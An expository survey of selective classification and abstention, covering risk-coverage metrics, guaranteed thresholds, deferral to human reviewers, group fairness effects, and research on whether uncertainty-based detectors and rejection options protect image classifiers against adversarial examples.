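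Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, so it is the right measure for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. Someone comparing two methods before choosing a threshold needs the chance that a new case will be both accepted and wrong. Because selective risk is divided by the number of accepted cases, it also depends on very few predictions at low coverage. At 10% coverage, a single error gives the second model in the table a selective risk of 100%, although only one input in ten receives a wrong answer. In this example, swapping an error with the correct prediction ranked just above it always raises AUGRC by 0.01. The same swap raises AURC by 0.011 if the error moves from rank 10 to rank 9, and by 0.1 if it moves from rank 2 to rank 1.

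This weighting can reverse the ranking of two methods. Traub and colleagues found an example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where AURC rated one method above another that was more accurate and ranked uncertainty better. The cause was a handful of confident errors, mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the labels. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. A hospital that has already fixed its threshold needs neither average and can look at the selective risk at that threshold.

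### Why ranking and calibration are separate virtues

At a fixed coverage, selective risk depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores therefore leaves selective risk unchanged, however much it distorts their calibration.

A confidence threshold based on the losses from errors and abstentions requires calibrated confidence. Suppose a model reports 85% confidence on scans that it gets right 70% of the time. Under Chow's rule with $c=0.2$, the model answers when its confidence is at least 80%, so it answers these scans. Its average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.2 if it had abstained. Recalibration lowers the reported confidence to 70%, and the model abstains.

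Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared calibration and selective performance in three networks of different sizes, trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Temperature scaling improved calibration in all three but barely changed their selective performance. Ensembles of five networks improved selective performance the most, because averaging several networks reorders the predictions. Some recalibration methods can make selective performance worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores within a range with one value, so the system can no longer rank those inputs for rejection. In language models that reason before answering, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, similarly reduced calibration error by rescaling existing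 scores, and improved selective prediction by training new ones.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 1% error on a test sample may do so partly by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a method for choosing a threshold whose true selective risk stays below a target $r^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method needs a trained classifier, any confidence score, and $m$ labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs.

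At a candidate threshold, suppose the classifier answers $n$ of the examples and gets $k$ of them wrong. The method computes an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta' .$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. If the true rate were higher, this probability would be less than $\delta'$. A binary search then lowers the threshold whenever the bound is below the target and raises it otherwise. Since the search tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds, each bound is allowed a failure probability of $\delta'=\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$.

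The formula shows how much data a strict guarantee needs. With no errors, it reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta'$. For $\delta'=0.001$, 100 correct answers in a row guarantee only that the risk is below 6.7%, and guaranteeing a risk below 1% takes 688.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network that was 93.5% accurate and set $\delta=0.001$. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

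The network achieves this low error rate by withholding many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it would misclassify about 650. With the 1% threshold, it would send about 2,140 images for review, including about 570 of the errors, and about 70 errors would remain among the images it answered. Nearly three-quarters of the images sent for review would be ones it had classified correctly.

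The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a bad score makes the system abstain much more often. Pugnana and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 methods, setting the target error rate at one tenth of the rate from always guessing the most common class. The best method answered 56% of inputs on average, and the worst answered about 40 percentage points fewer. The guarantee also depends on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the labelled examples. A new scanner or an attacker who chooses the inputs can break that assumption.

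### Learned rejection

A network can also learn when to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) puts three outputs on top of shared layers. The first predicts the answer, and the second produces a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to accept it. Training minimises the average loss on accepted inputs, with a penalty if coverage falls below a target. With only these two outputs, the network could learn too little from the inputs it rejects and overfit the rest. A third output, used only during training, therefore predicts the answer for every input. Other designs add "abstain" to the possible answers and adjust the loss so that the network chooses it for difficult inputs.

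Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that SelectiveNet, which learns to select inputs, had lower selective risk than a threshold on softmax confidence. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods like this do better because their training produces classifiers that generalise better, rather than because of how they select inputs. A more accurate classifier can make fewer errors at a given coverage even if its uncertainty ranking is no better. The paper recommends keeping the training method, discarding the learned selector, and ranking predictions by softmax confidence.

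A larger comparison by Pugnana and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It tested 18 methods on 44 datasets (20 image and 24 tabular) at coverages from 70% to 99%. An ensemble that used average softmax confidence to decide which inputs to answer had the best average rank at every coverage, and a single network with a plain softmax threshold was close behind on mean error. Differences among the leading 8 to 14 methods were not statistically significant. On datasets with more than two classes, the two weakest methods both trained the classifier on half of the data and used the other half to learn where it makes mistakes. This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation, since halving the training data should weaken the classifier.

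### The gap to an ideal selector

An ideal selector would accept every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy $a$, selective accuracy at coverage $c$ would then be 1 when $c\le a$ and $a/c$ when $c>a$. Both models in the ten-prediction example have $a=0.7$, so an ideal selector would make no errors at half coverage. The first model's selective accuracy at that coverage is 20 percentage points below the ideal, and the second's is 40 points below. At 80% coverage, even an ideal selector would have a risk of 12.5%, because only seven of the eight accepted answers can be right.

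Rabanser and Papernot proved an upper bound on this gap that adds up four sources of error, and added a fifth term for practical imperfections:

| Term | Source | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the answer | Repeated labels, if the noise comes from labelling |
| Approximation | The classifier is too simple for the task | A larger model |
| Ranking | The score places wrong predictions above right ones | Ensembles, or scores learned from the network's features |
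| Statistical | The test sample is small | More validation data |
| Remaining slack | Imperfect training, and distribution shift | Better optimisation, and adaptation to the new data |

In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal, and performance was further from it on images that human labellers disagreed about. The result is an upper bound, so the terms can add up to more than the actual gap. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the terms interact. For example, a larger model often ranks its predictions better too. The table is best read as a list of things to check, and it doesn't show how much of the gap each one causes.

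An engineer can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict, from the first network's features, whether each of that network's answers is right. If the second model finds errors better than the confidence score does, the features contain information about errors that the score doesn't capture.

Selective accuracy falls further below the ideal as distribution shift grows, even though the ideal curve already allows for the loss of overall accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found this when they corrupted CIFAR-10 images with increasing severity and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from a different hospital. Abstention therefore became less useful in the conditions where the classifier made more mistakes. Chow's rule doesn't prevent this, because it assumes correct probabilities. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which withholds predictions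 close to the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, which withholds them on inputs far from the training data. In one medical system they cite, a novelty detector blocks predictions for patients younger than any in the training set. A system that has to handle both kinds of input needs both kinds of rejection, and researchers have only recently begun to work out how best to combine them.

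### Unequal effects across groups

A good risk-coverage curve for the whole population can hide a bad one for part of it. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2021 result by Jones and colleagues that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the difference between social groups. A constructed example with 100 patients in each group shows how this can happen:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
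| Accuracy on all patients | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Correct predictions withheld | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy on accepted predictions | 97.5% | 80% | 90% |

The confidence score distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions in group A but not in group B, where the model withholds 40% of its predictions without improving accuracy on the rest. The accuracy gap between the groups grows from 10 to 17.5 percentage points. A guarantee of 10% error overall would be true but of little use to group B.

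Rare classes are at a similar disadvantage. On seven datasets where the rarer of two classes made up at most a quarter of the cases, Pugnana and colleagues measured how common that class was among the accepted predictions. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods reduced its share to less than half of that in the population. With SelectiveNet, a disease that affects 10% of patients would affect fewer than 4% of those whose predictions the system accepts. Only two methods, both designed for imbalanced data, kept the share roughly constant. Withholding predictions for most of the sick patients may be right if they are then sent to a specialist, but it is a serious problem if they go to the back of a queue.

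### Deferral to a person

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, but a human reviewer also makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some cases than on others. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the reviewer is right about input $x$, and let $k$ be the cost of the review. Deferring then costs $k+1-h(x)$ on average, and the same reasoning as before says that the model should answer when

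$$p\ge h(x)-k .$$

Suppose $k=0.05$. If a specialist recognises a common disease 95% of the time, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 0.90. For a rare condition that the specialist gets right 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.55. A single threshold of 0.90 would send the specialist many scans that the model is more likely to get right.

Learning to defer, which Ruggieri and Pugnana describe as a relative of selective prediction, trains the classifier and the deferral rule together so that training can focus on the cases the model will keep. A model trained to do well on every input may work less well with a human than one trained this way. Learning $h(x)$ is difficult because the designer typically has the expert's answers for only a small sample of cases, and the expert may be inconsistent or use information that the model never receives, such as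 further test results.

Reviewers also have limited time. A hospital that has 1,000 scans a day and specialists with time to review 50 would set coverage at 95% by choosing the threshold that rejects the least confident 5% of a held-out sample. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, actual coverage usually came within a few percentage points of the target. But even a drop to 93% would give the specialists 70 scans instead of 50, or 40% more. Shifted data can cause much larger deviations.

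How people respond to deferred cases also affects the outcome, but Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of only one study of how selective prediction affects human decision makers, by Bondi and colleagues in 2022. It found that telling people the system had deferred, but not showing them its prediction, could improve their performance. The reviewer's accuracy therefore depends partly on what the screen displays, so a hospital would have to measure it with its own staff and interface.

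## Using uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs

From about 2017, several researchers proposed using uncertainty scores to detect attacks as well as accidental failures. They reasoned that an adversarial example is an unnatural input, so it should lie away from the training data even if it looks ordinary to a person. Epistemic uncertainty should be high there, so a threshold on it would detect the attack and let the model abstain. A hospital could then use the same threshold to flag both scans from an unfamiliar machine and scans that someone had tampered with.

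### The first detectors

Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two detectors based on this reasoning. One estimates how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer, and rejects inputs from sparse regions. The other uses Monte Carlo dropout. It takes the probability vectors $p_1,\dots,p_M$ from $M$ runs, with average $\bar p$, and rejects the input if

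$$U(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert p_m\rVert^2-\lVert\bar p\rVert^2$$

exceeds a threshold. This is the sum of the variances of the individual probabilities. If half the runs give 90/10 and half give 10/90, $U$ is 0.32. If every run gives the same answer, $U$ is zero.

The dropout detector does well against simple attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the model's loss $L$ changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss:

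$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,y)\bigr).$$

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the detector caught 96% of the examples from FGSM and one other simple attack, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. Smith and Gal (2018) then reported that the epistemic part of dropout uncertainty could also help detect stronger attacks on photographs of cats and dogs.

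### Attackers who know about the detector

The 96% figure comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested Feinman's detectors and eight others. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows the method but not the trained detector, and one who knows everything. Their attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack defeated all ten.

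The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker was unaware of it. For 80% of the images, the adversarial example lay in a denser region than the original photograph, so adversarial examples do not generally lie away from the training data, at least in this network's features. On MNIST, the detector made attacks harder by raising the average size of the change from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean distance, which is large enough that a person may start to notice it.

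Dropout uncertainty performed better, detecting 75% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack also failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples. But it failed because its objective was badly scaled, which made gradient descent perform poorly, so the result was not good evidence that the detector was robust.

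In their second attempt, Carlini and Wagner sampled several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for one change that would make every copy give the same wrong answer. This agreement keeps the uncertainty $U$ small, so the detector accepts the input. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes of size 3.68 on MNIST and about five times the usual size on CIFAR-10, where they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken.

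Some apparent successes came from quirks of the data. One detector flagged adversarial MNIST digits by their unusual values in the components of the image that vary least. Those components consisted mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST, and the attacks had turned them slightly grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

False alarms can also make a detector useless. Another detector, a second network that takes the classifier's inner-layer activations as input, caught 81% of CIFAR-10 attacks made without knowledge of the detector, but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. If 10 inputs in 10,000 were attacks, it would catch about 8 and raise about 2,800 false alarms.

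### Tests on Bayesian networks

Dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian posterior, so a more faithful method might have given a more robust detector. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested this possibility. They also went back to Smith and Gal's code and found three errors:

- The network normalised its inner values using statistics of the current batch. Because the test processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, these statistics could reveal which kind of image was which.
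- The comparison set of noisy images had pixel values from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This made the noisy images nearly identical to one another and gave them very low uncertainty.
- The attack software applied the softmax function to outputs that were already probabilities. A second softmax turns a prediction of 100% cat into 73% cat and 27% dog, which weakens the attack by making the probabilities more even.

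With the errors corrected, the uncertainty score detected attacks no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference, and function-space variational inference, a newer version that optimises over the functions a network computes. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from its posterior. Changes to the images were kept within standard limits, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

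The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times in smaller steps and moves the input back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance from the original image. After 40 steps, the Bayesian networks classified less than 7% of images correctly on every dataset, and ordinary networks did about as badly. A second attack, PGD+, followed these 40 steps with another 40 that lowered the model's uncertainty while staying within the same distance.

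To measure detection, the researchers mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones first. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Suppose the model gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong:

| Share rejected | Perfect detector | Random rejection | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
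| 25% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average, as stated in the paper | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

The worst detector rejects all the clean images first. The paper's limits of 87.5% and 12.5% assume that accuracy changes linearly between 0% and 50% rejection. Accuracy follows a curve, so the exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%.

The scores under PGD+ were mostly close to the minimum:

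| Inference method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 41.3% | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational inference | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

A score below 50% means the threshold does harm, because it rejects more clean images than attacked ones. When the researchers replaced the attacks with random noise of comparable size, every score was above 97%. The networks tolerated noise of this size, so testing them with random changes would not have revealed a problem.

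Plain PGD also produced low uncertainty scores, although it is not designed to lower them. This is probably because it keeps increasing the loss after the answer has become wrong. With two possible answers, a model that gives the right one a probability of 45% already makes an error, but the entropy is still 0.99 bits. Pushing the probability down to 1% raises the loss further and lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. FGSM takes only one step, and the model remained more uncertain on its examples than on clean images, so a detector tested only against FGSM would have looked useful.

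The uncertainty threshold still did better than random rejection only with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had the highest score on FashionMNIST, but was worse than random there. Better inference may therefore offer some protection, but the network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues could not run the method on CIFAR-10 because it required too much computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's accuracy on attacked digits was below 1%, so it helped only by rejecting some of the errors.

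The same weakness affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues slightly altered images from outside the task, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, to lower the network's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, detection scores fell from about 80% to 15%, the lowest possible score. The network accepted the house numbers and rejected the photographs it had learned to classify.

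### Searching for confident errors

Detection fails because the uncertainty score is itself a function of the input. If the model $f$ rejects inputs whose uncertainty $u$ exceeds $\tau$, the attacker looks for an $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x')\neq y,\qquad u(x')\le\tau .$$

The detector adds one more condition to the attacker's search. Gradient descent can handle it the same way it handles the condition on the label, because the attacker can compute how $u$ changes with each pixel.

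An ensemble or a Bayesian network can be unsafe because networks trained on similar data often make the same mistake on a permitted input. On MNIST, 90% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner designed against one dropout network and its detector also fooled another pair trained on different images of digits. Natural inputs only occasionally lead all the members to the same confident mistake, but an attacker searches for inputs that do.

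This does not prove that every detector must fail, because for a given model and a small enough $\varepsilon$, there may be no input that meets all three conditions. But a detector that withstood strong attacks would be nearly as remarkable as a robust classifier, since Tramèr (2022) proved that such a detector can be converted into a robust classifier, though only by a very slow procedure.

### The dispute over Bayesian robustness

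*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian neural networks to have some protection against adversarial inputs. Suppose that all natural inputs lie on the line $x_2=0$ and the correct class is the sign of $x_1$. The training data include no points off the line, so the networks $x_1+5x_2$ and $x_1-5x_2$ fit them equally well. An attacker can fool the second network at $x_1=0.4$ by raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1, which changes its output from 0.4 to −0.1. The same change raises the first network's output from 0.4 to 0.9. The average of the two outputs remains 0.4, and the disagreement between them would give a warning.

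The theorem extends this cancellation to infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which behave like Gaussian processes. The average prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, $\sum_i c_i K(x,x_i)$. For a similarity of the form $K(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$, its slope in a direction $v$ is

$$\sum_i c_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i).$$

If all the data lie in a flat subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v\cdot x_i$ is zero, and so is the slope. The gradient therefore gives attackers no information about how to leave the subspace, even if each individual network is vulnerable. Within the subspace, the slope of the loss is also close to zero if the network has learned the task well.

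The theorem requires infinite width, averaging over the true posterior, and data on a flat subspace. Real networks meet the first two conditions only approximately, and real images probably do not lie on a flat subspace. The theorem also covers only attacks that use gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the averaging to help real networks too. In their experiments on MNIST with a radius of 0.1, a network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had 86% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 33% for an ordinary network.

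Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theory. This line of work had reported robust accuracy on MNIST of 97.0% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% for variational inference. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code and used a radius of 0.3, these figures fell to 2.2% and 0.07%. The original code had again applied the softmax twice. Very large logits had also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images and left the attack with no direction to follow.

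Another error was that the code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. A constructed example with four networks and two possible answers shows why this matters:

| Probability each network gives the right answer | Average of the four losses | Loss of the average prediction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
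| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 2.38 | 0.39 | Right |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Maximising the average of the losses favours the first outcome, in which the attack thoroughly fools one network but the model still answers correctly, while maximising the loss of the average prediction leads to the second.

The re-evaluation does not directly test the 86% figure, which comes from an experiment with a smaller radius. But the attack in that experiment also averaged gradients, and when Feng and colleagues tried smaller radii on their own networks, they found no marked advantage for Bayesian ones. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that their networks resisted an attack that only queries the model's outputs. This attack estimates the gradient from small differences between outputs, so a numerically flat loss might have weakened it too. The theorem still holds, but there is little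 reliable evidence that networks of practical size are close enough to its limit to benefit.

Feng and colleagues recommend several checks that would have caught these errors. A tester should check that the gradients do not vanish, and increase the attack radius until the model fails. If it never fails, the attack is probably faulty. The tester should also attack a fixed network drawn from the posterior, and target the uncertainty as well as the label.

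### Certified uncertainty

A certificate is a proof about every permitted input, so it does not depend on the strength of any particular attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) accept that tailored attacks can defeat uncertainty-based detectors, and calculate bounds on the model's output instead.

Their method draws weights from the posterior, puts a small box around each draw, and computes the range of values each unit could take for any weights in the box and any permitted input. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and an input between 1.8 and 2.2, their product lies between 1.62 and 2.42. Repeating steps like this through all the layers gives a range for the output. Combining the ranges, weighted by the posterior probability of each box, gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of each class.

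They applied this to a network that distinguishes speed limits from warning signs, allowing changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For one 50 km/h sign, the probability of "speed limit" could not fall below 0.81, so no permitted change could alter the answer. For a nonsense sign, no permitted change could raise the probability of either class to 0.75. A system that abstains below 0.75 would therefore reject the nonsense sign after any permitted change, a guarantee that the detectors lacked.

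Researchers have so far applied the method to fairly small problems. The traffic-sign network had 471,000 parameters and two classes, and the radius was a quarter of the usual 8/255. The researchers obtained useful bounds by combining certification with adversarial training, so Bayesian averaging alone does not explain them. In another test, they divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and certified about 74% of them as safe and about 21% as unsafe. A region counted as safe if more than 98% of the posterior gave the correct advice throughout it. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

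### Hard natural images

Some datasets called "adversarial" involve no attack on the model under test. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its creators selected because a standard classifier got them wrong. Manchingal uses it to compare the confidence of a standard network with that of an uncertainty-aware one. If the uncertainty-aware network is less confident in its errors, a confidence threshold will catch more of them, which is useful for a system that has to process unusual scenes. But the creators did not choose the photographs to lower that network's uncertainty, so the comparison is a test of distribution shift.

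Manchingal's thesis also includes an actual attack, FGSM on MNIST with changes of up to 0.05. That limit is one sixth of the radius Feng and colleagues used on the same digits. Their uncertainty scores partly withstood FGSM but failed under PGD. A claim of security would require testing the uncertainty-aware network against an attack that lowers its own uncertainty score.

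## Whether the option to abstain makes robustness easier

Noticing that someone has tampered with a medical scan seems easier than making the correct diagnosis despite the tampering. Many researchers therefore expected a classifier that can reject inputs to withstand attacks that defeat ordinary classifiers. Some later theorems suggest that rejection adds little, while others give guarantees that would be impossible without it. These results make different assumptions about the attacker, the penalty for rejecting an input and the available data.

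### Robust risk with and without rejection

Robust risk is one minus robust accuracy. For a classifier $f$ that always answers, $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the robust risk against an attacker who can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by some distance $d$.

Let $g$ be a detector, meaning a classifier that can also output $\bot$ to reject an input. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines its robust risk as

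$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(g)=\Pr\bigl[g(x)\neq y\ \text{ or some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ has } g(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\bigr].$$

Under this definition, rejecting a changed input does not count as an error, but rejecting a clean one does. Otherwise a detector that rejected every input would have a risk of zero.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector of robust risk $\beta$ at radius $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier of robust risk at most $\beta$ at radius $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier works as follows:

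1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and use the answer for that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ on a scan $x$, and an attacker changes $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its answer is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds an accepted input, because $x$ itself is accepted and close enough. Any input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector is right on every accepted input within that distance of $x$, so the classifier is right too.

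Suppose all inputs of class A lie at 0 on a line and all inputs of class B at 10, and a detector accepts only points within 1 of either. An attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 9 to get a wrong answer, so the detector is robust at any radius below 9. By the theorem, a classifier exists that is robust at any radius below 4.5. At radius 4.4, the attacker can move the input from 0 to 4.4. The detector rejects it, so the classifier searches the points from 0 to 8.8. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0 and 1, so the classifier answers A. The theorem doesn't always give the best classifier, since one that splits this line at 5 is robust at any radius below 5.

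The converse also holds. A classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently classified point within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose the detector accepts an attacked input $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$. Every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ then has the same label, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$. The halfway point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is right, so the label is correct. On the line, splitting at 5 and rejecting everything within 4.9 of the split gives a detector robust at 9.8. But the detector also rejects clean inputs near the boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

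Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips cannot turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip by choosing the nearest valid message, since two flips can turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111. In Tramèr's analogy, clean inputs are the valid messages and the attack is the noise.

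### A check on published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing the robust accuracy claimed for each at radius $\varepsilon$ with that of the best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known in 2021, usually by a wide margin. For example, a detector by Miller and colleagues was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of Euclidean size 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that size.

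Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but even an adaptive attack can be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack and reported at most 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms on CIFAR-10 at radius 4. With the 5% ordinary error rate also subtracted, robust accuracy would be at least 56%, while the best classifier had 10% at radius 2. On MNIST, they allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often have replaced one digit with another within that limit, so the good result probably reflects a weak attack.

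The theorem does not prove any of these claims false. The classifier it constructs is far too slow to use, because searching for an accepted input near a rejected one is intractable for a neural network. An efficient robust detector could therefore exist even if no efficient robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this explains the claims, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust. Robustness seems to be limited by data instead, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but much less on new ones. His construction requires no additional data, so a data-efficient robust detector would imply an equally data-efficient robust classifier.

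The theorem is also compatible with rejection doubling the radius within which a model is robust. Among certified defences, whose robustness is proven, the best classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

### The cost of a rejection

A wider rejection region makes wrong answers harder to cause and rejections easier to force. On the same line, split at 5, an attacker who starts at 0 has to move about this far:

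| Rejected points | To force a rejection | To cause a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | not possible | 5 |
| 3.5 to 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 9 |

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved a general trade-off of this kind in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. If the decision boundary stays fixed, enlarging the rejection region reduces errors on attacked inputs but increases errors on clean ones, where a rejection counts as an error. This follows almost directly from how they count errors, and it does not show how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness. For inputs with one feature, they also derived a condition for the best rejection region. The ratio of errors avoided on attacked inputs to answers lost on clean ones must be the same at every edge, since otherwise moving one edge outwards and another inwards would improve the result.

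Tramèr's definition does not penalise forced rejections, which favours the widest region. But a self-driving car that rejects a speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, so an attacker who can force rejections can disrupt the service. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example from MNIST, with pixel brightness measured from 0 to 1. One earlier defence had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection against changes of up to 0.4, and rejected fewer than 2% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of digits, a change of 0.02 or less could make it reject the digit.

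Chen and colleagues therefore charge more for rejecting slightly changed inputs than heavily changed ones. Let $\ell(s)$ be the loss from rejecting an input that the attacker has moved by distance $s$. It is 1 for a clean input and never increases with $s$. The total robust loss is the average, over clean inputs, of the greatest loss the attacker can cause:

$$L_\varepsilon(g)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\lambda(x')\Bigr],\qquad
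\lambda(x')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ \ell\bigl(d(x,x')\bigr) & \text{if } g \text{ rejects } x'\\ 0 & \text{if the answer is right.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the attacker on the line can move an input by up to 6, and a rejection counts as a loss of 1 if the input was moved by 3 or less and as no loss if it was moved further. Without rejection, the attacker can cause an error on every input, so the loss is 1. Rejecting points from 1 to 9 also gives a loss of 1, because the attacker can force rejections with moves of 3 or less. Rejecting only points from 3.5 to 6.5 gives a loss of zero.

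Chen and colleagues proved a general version for two classes. Take a classifier $f$ and reject everything within $w$ of its boundary. The share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error within $\varepsilon$, or force a rejection within a smaller distance $a$, is then at most $R_{\varepsilon'}(f)$, where

$$\varepsilon'=\max(a+w,\ \varepsilon-w).$$

In the example, $a=3$, $w=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=6$, so $\varepsilon'=4.5$, and the classifier that splits the line at 5 has zero robust risk at radius $\varepsilon'$. Rejection therefore helps when many inputs are far enough from the boundary that an attack of size $\varepsilon'$ cannot move them across it, but an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can.

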